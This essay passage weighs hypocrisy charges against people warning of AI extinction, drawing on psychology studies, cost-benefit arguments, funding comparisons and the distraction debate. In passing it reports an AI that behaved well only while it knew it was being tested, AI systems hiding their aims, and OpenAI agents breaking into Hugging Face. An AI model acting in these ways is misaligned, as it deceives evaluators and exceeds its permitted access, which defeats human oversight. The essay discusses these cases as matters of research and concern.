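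Aikin also argues that a person's hypocrisy can be evidence for their case, a move he calls "tu quoque judo". If even Gore, who has money and a motive to avoid embarrassment, can't do without planes, that shows how little governments and industry have done to provide alternatives. Similarly, the father who can't stop smoking is good evidence that cigarettes are addictive.

AI companies can use the same defence, and Amodei's request for an exemption from competition law fits it well. But they have less excuse than the passenger in his seat, who isn't making the robbery worse or earning money from it. A company that races gives its rivals a reason to hurry and hopes to profit. Companies can also act alone, as Anthropic did when it delayed its next model, so the defence excuses them only from steps that would achieve nothing unless their rivals joined in.

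### "Who are you to blame me?"

Jeff and Kate both cheat on the entrance test for law school. When Jeff blames Kate for it, she calls him a hypocrite and asks who he is to blame her. In *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame*, Fritz and Miller use this example to argue that hypocrites lose their standing to blame, which is a kind of right. Jeff is disposed to blame others for cheating but not himself, and has no good reason for the difference. In their view, people have the right to blame each other because they are moral equals, and Jeff rejects that equality by making an exception of himself. If he felt remorse and blamed himself too, he could still blame Kate.

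Jeff loses only his standing to criticize cheating, and Kate still cheated whether or not he is entitled to say so. By the same reasoning, a person who neglects their health loses at most the right to scold others for neglecting theirs.

Forecasting extinction doesn't require blaming anyone, but some people who make the forecast also blame AI companies. Coxon, for instance, accused two companies he had worked for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on blame discusses complicity as a separate problem from hypocrisy: someone who helped with a wrong, for example by supplying the means, seems badly placed to condemn it. If Coxon were unwilling to blame himself for his part, his former colleagues might have a fair retort, but it wouldn't settle whether he was right.

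Philosophers also disagree about whether people should use the retort. The encyclopedia cites Macalester Bell, who doubts that dismissing hypocritical critics is wise, and notes that people may ask "who are you?" just to evade the criticism.

### Why people dislike hypocrites

People care a lot about hypocrisy, even though it rarely bears on whether a claim is true. *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers, Bloom and colleagues, 2017) explains this by false signalling. When someone condemns an act, listeners assume that the person doesn't do it, so a hypocrite gains a good reputation by deception.

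The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes the five experiments. In the first, 619 people read stories about misconduct such as cheating in an exam. They thought better of a character who condemned it, but only if they didn't know how that character behaved. In the second, condemning bad behaviour improved a character's reputation more than saying "I don't do that".

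In the third, 451 people read stories such as one in which Becky and a friend discuss an acquaintance who downloads music illegally. Becky either calls this wrong, says that she doesn't do it, or makes no comment, and then downloads music illegally herself. On a scale where higher is better, participants gave the hypocrites an average of 32, the liars 36 and those who had made no comment 45. Hypocrites scored about a quarter of a standard deviation below liars, who scored more than half a standard deviation below those who had made no comment.

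A later replication with 338 people produced averages of 35, 36 and 47. It confirmed that people think worse of hypocrites and liars than of those who misbehave and say nothing, but not that they think worse of hypocrites than of liars. The sample was too small to rule out a modest difference between those two.

The fourth experiment tested the theory most directly, using "honest hypocrites", who condemn something but admit they sometimes do it. Participants judged them no more harshly than people who did the same thing and kept quiet. In the fifth, hypocrites who confessed to an unrelated but equally serious offence were not judged as leniently. People seem to mind the deception more than the inconsistency.

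If so, people should not much resent an AI researcher for eating badly, because a warning about AI doesn't imply that the speaker eats well. The friends on LessWrong may have been disappointed because they had heard that the man was exceptionally rational and assumed he would be rational about his health too. The theory also suggests that AI companies can soften the charge by admitting the tension in their position, as Anthropic does when it calls its strategy a bet. The admission may improve Anthropic's reputation, but it doesn't make its models safer.

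Being candid can also backfire. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, researchers who studied the social costs of taking nuanced moral positions conclude that admitting to nuance can hurt a speaker even more than hypocrisy. An executive who says that building dangerous technology is sometimes right might therefore lose more trust than one who condemns the race to build it and joins anyway.

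### Climate researchers with high energy bills

Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber measured how much a speaker's conduct affects an audience. Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible when they practice what they preach* (2016) describes their first study, in which about 3,000 Americans read fictional stories about a climate researcher who gave advice on saving energy. The stories differed in how much energy the researcher used.

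The same team repeated part of the study with 3,646 people. Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019), in *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*, asked each participant to imagine a talk by a distinguished researcher. The researcher urges the audience to fly less, save energy at home and use public transport, and recommends one of six policies, such as a carbon tax. Someone then asks about his home. Some participants read that it was modest, with a low energy bill, and the others that it was large, with a high bill and no energy-efficient appliances.

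Participants answered six questions about the researcher, and the team combined the answers into a credibility score from −1 to +1. The average was 0.51 for the researcher with the low bill and 0.07 for the one with the high bill. The 2016 scores were similar, at 0.55 and 0.00, so the effect is large and has been replicated once.

However, one of the six questions asked whether the researcher's behaviour was consistent with his advice, which is close to asking whether participants had read the story. A gap of 0.44 equals about five points on the sum of the six answers, each on a five-point scale. If answers to the consistency question differed by two and a half points, that question alone would account for nearly half of the gap.

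The researcher's energy bill had much less effect on support for the policies than on his credibility. The high bill reduced support for most of them by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and for renewable energy by a statistically insignificant 0.07. As a share of the whole scale, credibility fell by 22% and policy support by about 5%. It seems fairly sensible that the audience's trust in him fell much more than its support for his policies.

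In a further experiment, 1,772 people found a researcher who had cut his flying or energy use about as credible as one who had always been frugal. Attari and colleagues say they don't know how long such effects last, or whether survey answers predict behavior.

*Climate hypocrisy attacks are bipartisan, but their psychological impact is unequal* (Niella, Navajas and Deroy, 2025), a newer study, reports two experiments with 962 Americans that came closer to measuring action. Participants judged the same harmful behaviour more severely when the person had preached about the climate. The penalty was weaker among strong supporters of climate policy, so the accusation works best on people who were already doubtful. In the second experiment, participants also divided an imaginary $100 among charities, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's choice with real money. Reading about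 hypocrisy rather than harm alone made no detectable difference to what they gave.

Reactions to hypocrisy may vary by culture. Effron, Markus and colleagues found in *Hypocrisy and Culture* that people respond to it more harshly in cultures that emphasise independence than in those that emphasise interdependence.

The comparison with AI is imperfect. The climate researcher tells people to use less energy but uses a lot himself, which adds slightly to the problem he describes. AI researchers seldom tell others what to eat, and their own diets don't make AI more dangerous, so eating badly would probably damage their credibility much less. The experiments are a better guide to how people would react to an executive who calls for an AI slowdown while ordering more computers.

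### Who has to prove what?

A critic might agree that personal habits are irrelevant and still ask why anyone should act on such a speculative warning. Huw Price and Matthew Connelly had already answered the *Nature* editorial on the principle that the worse a disaster would be, the less probable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. In a later paper, Price (2024) develops that answer and proposes the paper's title, *Big bang, low bar*, as a slogan for the principle.

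The principle follows from the rule used earlier to decide whether a change of diet is worthwhile. If a danger has probability p and would cause a loss L, and a precaution that costs c would prevent it, then skipping the precaution makes sense only when

p < c / L

If the loss is a thousand times greater, the probability has to be a thousand times smaller.

Price follows the philosopher Heather Douglas in arguing that the burden of proof should depend on which mistake is worse. Emergency doctors test many healthy people with chest pain, because sending home someone who is having a heart attack is far worse than running an unnecessary test. Criminal courts acquit some guilty people to avoid convicting innocent ones. Wrongly dismissing the danger from AI could lead to eight billion deaths, so Price puts the burden on those who want to dismiss it, even if they are experts.

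He also advises people who bring unwelcome warnings to expect attacks on their character and motives, and decision-makers to ignore these attacks unless they bear on the credibility of the warning. This advice applies directly to the inconsistency charge. When engineers advised against launching *Challenger*, a NASA official said he was "appalled" by the recommendation. NASA's managers later said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, a rate much closer to the engineers' estimate.

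The strongest objection is that too many dangers would meet so low a bar. Philosophers illustrate this with Pascal's mugging, in which an unarmed man demands your wallet and threatens to kill a billion people by magic if you refuse. He is almost certainly lying, but if you multiply even a tiny probability by enough deaths, you ought to pay, and he can always name a larger number. Price accepts that the objection is reasonable in general, but answers that any practical response has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm, and that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny.

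His point about probabilities answers the comparison with the mugger well. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% was among the lower estimates of extinction risk, and it is 38,000 times Price's aviation limit of one in ten million. A critic who puts the risk below that limit has to explain how people with excellent forecasting records could be wrong by so much.

But the objection is harder to answer when we are deciding what to do about the danger. Applied strictly, the slogan would require far more safety than the aviation figure. Suppose a plane carries 150 people and has a one in ten million chance of a crash that kills them all. For a new technology to cause no more expected deaths than that one flight, its chance of killing everyone would have to be below about two in a million billion. Nobody could show that any powerful technology is that safe. Caution could also lead to catastrophe.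 If someone claims a one in a million chance that AI would prevent a pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone, the slogan becomes a reason to build AI quickly.

The standard of proof should therefore depend on the proposed response as well as the danger. Studying a risk is cheap, so a modest probability of extinction is more than enough to justify it, and Price is right that *Nature* had no grounds for dismissing the subject. Stopping an industry is expensive and may create other dangers, so people who want to do that need to show that the risk from AI outweighs the expense and any new dangers, not just that their critics can't prove the risk negligible.

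Price's reliance on expertise also gives the critic an argument. If we should listen to AI researchers and not to the mugger because the researchers know what they are talking about, then evidence about their honesty and judgement matters. Their weight would be much weaker evidence of either than their past forecasts or their shares in AI companies.

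## Do neglectedness and comparative advantage justify working on AI risk instead of diet?

Someone can accept that AI might kill everyone and still think that a talented person should work on heart disease, which already kills millions of people a year. The usual reply is that many people work on heart disease and few work on extinction risk from AI, so one more person would make more difference working on AI risk. Someone who worries about AI may add that they are a programmer and would be no use in cardiology. Both replies use familiar economic ideas, but they are easy to overuse.

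### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

The first reply relies on a method for comparing problems, which 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* explains in detail. 80,000 Hours is a careers advice charity named after the rough number of hours in a working life. Its method combines three things: how much good it would do to solve a problem (scale), how much of the problem extra resources would solve (tractability, which the charity calls solvability), and how few resources the problem gets now (neglectedness). Each can be written as a ratio:

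- Scale = good done / percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved / percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources / extra dollar

When we multiply the three factors, the percentages cancel and leave the good done per extra dollar, which is what a donor wants to know. The same calculation works for an extra year of someone's labour.

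In this example, with invented numbers, a smaller problem deserves the next million dollars.

| | Large problem | Small problem |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life lost each year | 100 million | 10 million |
| Current yearly spending | $10 billion | $100 million |
| Years saved by solving 1% of it | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Percentage solved by 1% more money | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Percentage increase from an extra $1 million | 0.01 | 1 |
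| Years saved by an extra $1 million | 500 | 5,000 |

The large problem does ten times as much harm, but an extra $1 million saves ten times as many years if spent on the small one. People usually take the best opportunities first, so each further dollar achieves less. The small problem's advantage therefore doesn't justify moving the whole $10 billion to it. If returns shrink in proportion to spending, the advantage disappears once the small problem's budget reaches $1 billion. The small problem would have no advantage even at its current budget if 1% more money solved only 0.005% of it.

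80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* gives an example of diminishing returns. In the 2000s, donors could have saved a life in sub-Saharan Africa for about $300 by paying for more childhood vaccinations. Large organisations have since funded most of those opportunities, and the cheapest life-saving programmes now cost about $3,000 per life saved.

### Comparative advantage

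Comparative advantage depends on what a person gives up by doing one job rather than another, though people often take it to mean being better than others at something.

Suppose Ana needs 2 hours to test an AI model for dangerous behaviour and 1 hour to write a diet plan for a heart patient. Ben needs 12 hours for a test and 2 hours for a plan. Ana is faster at both. But she could write two plans in the time one test takes her, while Ben could write six in the time one test takes him. Ana therefore has the comparative advantage in tests and Ben has it in plans, even though she writes plans twice as fast.

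If Ana and Ben each work 24 hours and divide the time equally between tests and plans, Ana completes 6 tests and 12 plans, and Ben completes 1 test and 6 plans. Together they complete 7 tests and 18 plans. If Ben instead writes only plans, he finishes 12. Ana can write the other 6 in 6 hours and spend her remaining 18 hours on tests, completing 9. The patients get as many plans as before, and two more tests.

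A critic who watched only Ana would see her spend three quarters of her time on AI and might conclude that she didn't care about heart patients, while one who watched only Ben would see no sign that he knew about AI risk. Together they address both problems better than they would if each tried to show balanced concern. 80,000 Hours gives similar advice to groups. It says that one person can focus on only one or two areas, but a large group should spread out, with each member considering which areas need more people and where they have a comparative advantage.

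The argument equally excuses a cardiologist who ignores AI and an AI researcher who ignores cardiology. It also assumes somebody is doing the other job. If Ben quits, the patients lose most of their plans, and Ana may have to write more plans herself. Comparative advantage helps decide who does which job, but a society still has to decide how much of each kind of work it wants.

Donors have to rely on neglectedness rather than comparative advantage, because a programmer's dollar buys as many mosquito nets as a doctor's.

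Some work helps with both present and future dangers. In 2021 Daron Acemoglu urged readers to recognise the costs AI was already imposing and "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence". Alexander replied in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* that people can take one concern seriously without dropping the other. Research into how an AI system reaches its decisions could help people check the algorithms that courts use in parole cases, and later catch an AI that is hiding its aims. Alexander admitted that he himself found much of the case about present harms unconvincing.

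### Nobody can eat well for someone else

Neglectedness and comparative advantage are answers to the priorities version of the charge, but they don't help with the personal version. Ana can leave diet plans to Ben because a patient doesn't mind who wrote them, but Ben can't eat well on her behalf. If she lives on pizza, more nutrition research won't help her arteries. She could save some effort by hiring a cook or buying healthy ready meals, but she would still have to eat the food herself.

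If anything, neglectedness is a reason for Ana to work on her diet, because nobody else can improve it for her. The number of cardiologists in the world doesn't excuse her from trying, though she may have another good excuse.

### Where the money goes

The claim that few people work on AI risk was much truer two years ago. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the field's largest philanthropic funder. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports AI safety commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026.

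The best source for the other funders is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform that raises money for charitable projects. Its rows add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026.

The National Institutes of Health, the main American agency for medical research, spent an estimated $1.9 billion on about 4,600 nutrition research projects in fiscal year 2019. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has put the medical costs of obesity in the United States at nearly $173 billion a year and the cost of heart disease at about $250 billion.

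| Yearly amount | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $351 million (2025), over $1 billion (2026, expected) | Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field |
| $570 million (2025), $1.85 billion (2026, expected) | Giving by all the AI safety funders that Manifund lists |
| $1.9 billion (fiscal 2019) | NIH research on nutrition |
| $173 billion (2019 prices) | American medical costs from obesity |
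| $250 billion (around 2019) | American heart disease: care, medicines and output lost through early death |

These totals are all rough. Manifund's figures leave out what AI companies and governments spend on safety, and they count some money twice because funders give to one another. They also include work that has little to do with extinction. For example, the OpenAI Foundation's expected $250 million is for a programme that also covers AI's effects on young people. NIH's *Funding for Various Research, Condition, and Disease Categories (RCDC)* (2026) explains that the agency doesn't budget by disease and that its categories overlap. A study of diet and heart attacks could count under both nutrition and heart disease, so adding the categories would overstate the total.

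Still, private giving for AI safety has risen in one year from less than a third of what NIH spent on nutrition research in 2019 to about the same amount. A scientist choosing between the two fields can no longer assume that AI safety is less well funded. The total cost of heart disease is over a hundred times AI safety funding, but most of that cost is treatment for people who are already ill or output lost when they die. 80,000 Hours warns that defining a problem narrowly or broadly can make it look more or less pressing, and both sides can do that here.

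Spending also has to be compared with the size of the problem. A 3% chance that AI kills everyone within 30 years comes to an average of 8 million expected deaths a year, somewhat more than the 5.91 million cardiovascular deaths that researchers attributed to diet in 2023. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100 comes to about 400,000 a year. Someone who accepts the higher figure can argue that AI is as big a problem as diet and gets far less money in total. With the lower figure, the case for working on AI risk depends much more on what the money can achieve.

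### Is AI risk still neglected?

80,000 Hours' rule of thumb is that progress on a problem is roughly ten times harder when the problem has ten times the resources. If that holds for AI safety, an extra dollar in 2026 achieves less than a third of what it achieved in 2025. Politicians have also begun to notice the problem, as the senators' response to Coxon's post showed.

AI safety may get much more money. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports a forecast by Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, that wealth from AI will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. If a tenth of that went to AI safety, it would triple this year's total. But the forecast depends on AI companies keeping their value, and a fall in their share prices would leave less money for scrutinising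 them.

A field can lack people as well as money. Coefficient Giving says the main thing preventing it from doing more is a shortage of staff to work on promising projects. It is recruiting, so it has a reason to say this, but the claim is plausible in a field whose budget has tripled in a year. A capable researcher could therefore still have a strong case for working on AI safety, even though a small donor's case for giving to it has become considerably weaker.

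The foundation also thinks that transformative AI may arrive within a few years and that it is finding more projects worth funding. If it is right, the problem has become less neglected but also more urgent and perhaps more tractable, so the value of an extra dollar may not have fallen by two thirds.

Nobody can measure these factors closely enough to say which change has been larger. 80,000 Hours scores problems on a scale where two points mean a factor of ten, and it treats a difference of three points or less, a factor of about thirty, as a close call. By that standard, the choice between AI safety and another cause would be a close call even if AI safety were five times better.

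### Neglected for a good reason?

A problem may get little money because little can be done about it, so neglect is a reason to work on a problem only if people are neglecting it for bad reasons. 80,000 Hours itself gives the example of ageing. Almost two thirds of the world's ill health results from ageing in some way, and only a few institutes work on preventing its causes, but many scientists think ageing is extremely hard to prevent.

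AI risk is neglected for at least one bad reason. A drug company can sell a weight-loss injection to the person who benefits from it, but nobody can sell one customer protection from human extinction. Economists call such protection a public good, and they expect markets to supply too little of it. A country that pays to make AI safer also gets only part of the benefit, so each government would like another to pay. We should therefore expect people to spend too little on reducing the danger even if they understand it perfectly.

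This doesn't show that spending more would work. According to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, doubling the resources for a problem might reduce its harm by 10% to 100% where progress is easy, but by only 1% where it is slow. So tractability can differ by a factor of a hundred, which is enough to offset the whole difference in spending between AI safety and heart disease.

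The evidence on AI is thin. Money has paid for some useful work. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that received a $36 million grant from Coefficient, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and its chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI's offices with two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems. But nobody knows whether this work reduced the chance of extinction, or by how much.

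Efforts to help can do harm. 80,000 Hours describes Scared Straight, an American programme that showed young offenders what prison was like to frighten them out of crime. Participants committed fewer crimes afterwards, and the programme spread to more than 30 states. But similar young people who had not taken part improved even more, so the programme had probably caused crime. Researchers could discover this because they had a comparison group. An advantage of working on diet is that dietary trials have comparison groups too, which will never be possible for human extinction.

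### A case that counts only people alive today

80,000 Hours judges scale mostly by the effect on future generations. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that worry about AI extinction doesn't depend on longtermism, the view that we should give great weight to the distant future. Critics often assume that it does, but Shulman and Thornley use the ordinary cost-benefit analysis that American agencies apply to road safety and pollution.

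They start with estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or 83%. That leaves a 17% chance of at least one, which is about 1.85% per decade. They assume that such a catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of the world's 9 billion people. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe over the next decade is then about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

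They propose a package of precautions, including vaccine research, monitoring wastewater for new germs, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to reduce the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. That reduction would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation.

To put a price on the lives saved, Shulman and Thornley use the value of a statistical life, which agencies estimate from what people will pay to reduce small risks of death. At the lowest figure used by the Department of Transportation, $7 million, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years, and they discount the benefit by 7% a year. It is still worth $646 billion, well above the cost. Americans who are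 already alive would receive about 80% of the life-years saved, so the package is worth $517 billion to them alone.

The weakest step is the estimate that the package would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a thousand worlds like ours and consider whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. They find this plausible and think 0.5 points is a better estimate, but they don't derive either number from evidence. If the true reduction were 0.05 points, the package would fail the test under their cautious assumptions.

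The AI part looks easier to justify. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, and on the same assumptions this would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about one in 65,000. Ord's estimate of 10% per century is about 1% per decade, so the spending would have to remove only about 1/700 of that risk. But Ord's figure is for existential catastrophe rather than mass death, so the benefit may be smaller.

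This is a good answer to a critic who says that only people with strange views about the far future should want governments to act, but a weaker one to a critic who would rather spend the money on malaria. If we count people everywhere, reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves 5 million lives in expectation, so the $400 billion package costs about $80,000 per life. The charity evaluator GiveWell has estimated that mosquito nets can save a life for about $5,000. To match that, the $10 billion for AI would have to remove about 4% of the decade's danger on Ord's figures. It might, but that is much harder to believe than one part in 700. Donors have to choose between AI safety and mosquito nets, though American agencies usually don't.

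### How much does the future add?

Longtermists would answer that the malaria comparison leaves out nearly everyone who would benefit. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth at any one time for another billion years, which adds up to 10¹⁶ lives. With that many future lives at stake, reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point would be worth 100 million lives.

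Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that the reduction in risk that Bostrom calls tiny is actually enormous. Humanity has to survive every century, and making this one safer does little to protect the millions that follow. To have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting ten million centuries, humanity would need a risk of extinction below about two in a million per century, whereas many longtermists put this century's risk at 15% to 20%.

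He also objects that studies of one danger often ignore all the others. A well-known analysis of a $250 billion programme against biological threats put its cost, in one version, at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Thorstad recalculated this with a 20% total risk of extinction per century, and with a programme that lowered the biological risk in this century only. The cost rose to between $35,000 and $100,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities. With a total risk of 1% per century, it was between $1,800 and $5,000. (The third mistake in his title is to ignore how the size of the population may change.)

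These corrections lead to the odd conclusion that pessimists have less reason to care about the long-term future. The model in *High risk, low reward*, another of Thorstad's papers, shows why. Suppose every century of human life has the same value v, and humanity has the same chance r of dying out in each. The expected value of the future is then

V = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth 4 centuries, and at 0.1% it is worth 999. Halving only this century's risk raises the value from 4 centuries to 4.5 if the risk is 20% per century, and from 49 to 49.5 if it is 2%. The gain is half a century in both cases, because halving the higher risk removes ten times as much risk but protects a future only a tenth as long.

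Pessimists can avoid this result if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% after that, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if the high risk never ends. Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so soon. People who expect humanity to become wiser give few details of how. Others argue that richer societies will spend more on safety, but in the economic model behind this argument the danger comes from consumption, whereas most pessimists blame new technology.

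He explicitly leaves aside the possibility that AI itself could end the dangerous period, for example if a single powerful authority used it to control other risks. This is a serious omission for people who worry about AI, since many of them think superintelligence will settle humanity's future, for better or worse. But they would have to argue for that, and they might not want to save a world under one permanent authority.

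*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that the yearly risk may be much lower than he supposes, and that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving a billion years. Even a small chance of a long future can account for most of the future's expected length. Suppose there is a 90% chance that each later century carries a 20% extinction risk and a 10% chance that each carries a 0.1% risk. The expected future is then about 104 centuries long, compared with 4 if the risk were certain to be 20%. Thorstad's criticism is still useful against anyone who only multiplies 10¹⁶ lives by a small probability, but he hasn't shown that the future adds little.

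Nor does his criticism affect Shulman and Thornley's argument, which doesn't depend on counting future generations. Even in his most pessimistic model, the future adds to the loss from extinction. Eight billion people with 40 years left each would lose 320 billion years of life. At an extinction risk of 20% per century, humanity would last another five centuries on average, which is 4 trillion years of life if the population stays the same. Counting future generations therefore makes extinction about twelve times worse, which is a large difference but not an astronomical one.

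### The claims of people who are suffering now

All these calculations add up benefits to different people, which some philosophers think can be unfair. Suppose a doctor can either save a patient who is having a heart attack or lower everyone's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by one in a billion. The second choice saves eight lives on average. But if we compare people's claims one at a time, the patient has the strongest claim, because the patient would die without help, while each of the others would lose only a one-in-a-billion chance of survival. On this view, the doctor should help the patient, no matter how many other people there are.

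The usual answer is that small risks to many people add up to deaths, so a safer road junction saves somebody even if nobody learns who. This answer is weaker for extinction, where the doctor has a one in a billion chance of saving everyone and will otherwise save no one. But the patient's advantage shrinks as the reduction in risk gets larger. Shulman and Thornley's package would lower each person's risk of death by at least 550 micromorts, more than an average young adult faces from diet-related heart disease in five years. People have a reasonable claim to protection from a risk that large.

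Present victims may also have claims that don't depend on how much good the money would do. Thorstad mentions the view that duties to repair past wrongs come before duties to improve the far future. If the police arrest the wrong man because of a faulty face recognition system, the people responsible owe him compensation, even if the money would achieve more in AI safety research.

Such duties belong mainly to whoever caused the harm. They give an AI company or a police force a strong reason to deal with present victims before paying for research into extinction, but they give Ana no more reason to leave her job than anyone else has. Donors who grew rich from AI shares are somewhere in between, and if Berger's forecast is right, they will soon fund much of the field.

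## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

The priorities version of the charge often relies on the claim that talk of human extinction makes people pay less attention to the harm AI is doing now. Researchers call this the distraction hypothesis. *Nature*'s editors relied on it in 2023, as did several of the critics who answered Coxon in autumn 2026. If it is true, people who warn about extinction may be sincere and right about the danger but still do harm by talking about it so much.

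### How the distraction might work

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give the fullest account in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, written for the magazine *Noema* in July 2023, soon after the extinction statement. All four are AI researchers, and one is a vice president at Google. They point out that governments pass only so many laws a year, funders have limited money and academics can't study everything. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so public debate tends to settle on a few subjects. If extinction became a global priority, they expect it would take attention and money from mass surveillance, biased decisions by machines and the effects of AI on workers, and probably from climate change and pandemics too.

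Their most specific worry concerns regulation. A rule against releasing models openly makes sense to someone who fears that an AI will spread across networks beyond human control. But the same rule could make AI systems less transparent and monopolies harder to prevent. If researchers had to fill in questionnaires about extinction, they might spend less time checking whether their models reinforce social biases.

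Richards and colleagues compare extinction by AI to an asteroid strike. Governments spend little on preventing a strike because it is improbable and the money would do more good elsewhere. Someone who puts the chance of extinction by AI at 5% has no reason to accept the comparison, because it assumes that such an extinction is also very improbable. The essay accuses nobody of bad faith. It accepts that most of the researchers raising the alarm are sincere, and it asks for some research on extinction to continue.

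Other critics add that companies benefit when attention shifts to extinction. In the University of Washington press release, the bioethicist Nancy Jecker says technology leaders know that fear of distant calamities can eclipse present harms. She adds that most people in the industry needn't worry that a biased algorithm will refuse them a loan or parole. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, contrasts AI companies with the cigarette makers who met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that AI executives talk up a future harm to make present ones look small. In March 2023 some of them called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them stopped work.

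Richards and colleagues also claim that putting extinction first may make it harder to deal with known risks, but not the reverse. Limited attention can't explain this asymmetry, because every hour a legislature spends on face recognition is also an hour it doesn't spend on superintelligence. They also need to show that work on present harms protects people against later ones, and they argue that it does. For example, teaching people to resist manipulation by today's AI might make it harder for a superintelligence to manipulate them. But someone who wants to halt AI development could claim the opposite asymmetry with about as much reason, because a halt would also prevent some job losses and deepfakes.

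### Pandemics and pneumonia

The argument is older than the extinction statement. In 2021, Acemoglu told readers to stop worrying about superintelligence. Alexander objected in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* that present harm is not evidence against greater harm later. The wildfires that climate change is already causing, for example, are no reason to think it can't cause famine by 2100.

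Some of Alexander's readers then offered a better version of Acemoglu's argument. They suggested that the public has limited interest in AI, so interest in superintelligence leaves less for unemployment and autonomous weapons. Alexander answered them the next day in *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*, using two terms from economics. Two goods are substitutes if having more of one makes people want less of the other, as with tea and coffee, and complements if it makes them want more. Concerns about police violence and about police faking evidence are probably complements, because each makes people more suspicious of the police. Concerns about obstruction in Congress and about Covid in poor countries hardly affect each other.

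The distraction hypothesis requires present and future AI risks to be substitutes, so that attention to one reduces attention to the other. Alexander found that people don't talk about similar pairs of issues this way, and joked that the two kinds of AI risk would have to be the only substitutes "in the entire intellectual universe". Nobody says, for example, that we should stop preparing for pandemics because pneumonia is killing people today, or forget nuclear war because of the civil war in Ethiopia.

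This is a good reason to be suspicious of the complaint, but only weak evidence that it is false. Alexander himself remembered an article arguing that money for research on curing disabilities should go to supporting disabled people instead. He also suggested that campaigners may have a gentleman's agreement not to attack one another's causes. If so, we can't infer from their silence whether the causes compete. A pneumonia charity, for example, could lose donations to pandemic preparedness and not complain publicly.

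A separate question is whether research on present harms and research on long-term threats help each other. In *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, a reader argues that fixing today's problems will teach people something about the long-term threat, while work on the long-term threat may not help with today's problems. Alexander partly agrees, but replies that researchers can study small versions of future problems now. He mentions an AI that learned to recognise when it was being tested, behaved well during the test, and misbehaved again outside it. The same behaviour would cause trouble in a program used by a parole office and would be dangerous in a superintelligence.

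The line between present and future harms has also moved since 2021. Acemoglu's main example of a present harm was unemployment, but Alexander pointed out that Acemoglu's own study had found no discernible effect on employment across whole occupations or industries. In *Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Acemoglu now considers the abilities of the best models real and thinks giving in to fear is the worst response. He still worries about jobs, and doubts that liberal democracy could survive if 50% to 70% of people lost theirs. This concern is also a forecast, so a rule against discussing speculative harms would apply to it as well.

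### The quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety

Much of the dispute is between researchers in AI ethics, who mostly study bias, privacy, misinformation and other effects of existing systems, and researchers in AI safety, who mostly study how to keep control of much more capable ones. The mathematician Olle Häggström works mainly in AI safety, though he has taught AI ethics. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), he describes two ways attention to one field could affect the other. If the total attention to AI risks is fixed, any attention one field gains must come from the other. But alarm about one risk may also increase the total, and some of the increase may go to the other field.

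Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles a month about the risks of AI, 20 on extinction and 80 on present harms (these numbers are invented). Then the number on extinction rises to 50. If editors still print only 100 articles, those on present harms drop to 50, but if the alarm leads editors to print 150, those on present harms rise to 100. Present harms lose coverage only if the total grows by less than the 30 extra articles on extinction, and we can't work out whether that happens just by reasoning about finite attention.

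Häggström found that calls for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from AI ethics, although he had expected each side to accuse the other of stealing attention. He hears safety researchers complain about being told to stop talking, but almost never about the work that ethicists do. This may show that safety researchers are more generous, but it may also show that they already get the headlines and so have little reason to ask ethicists to be quiet.

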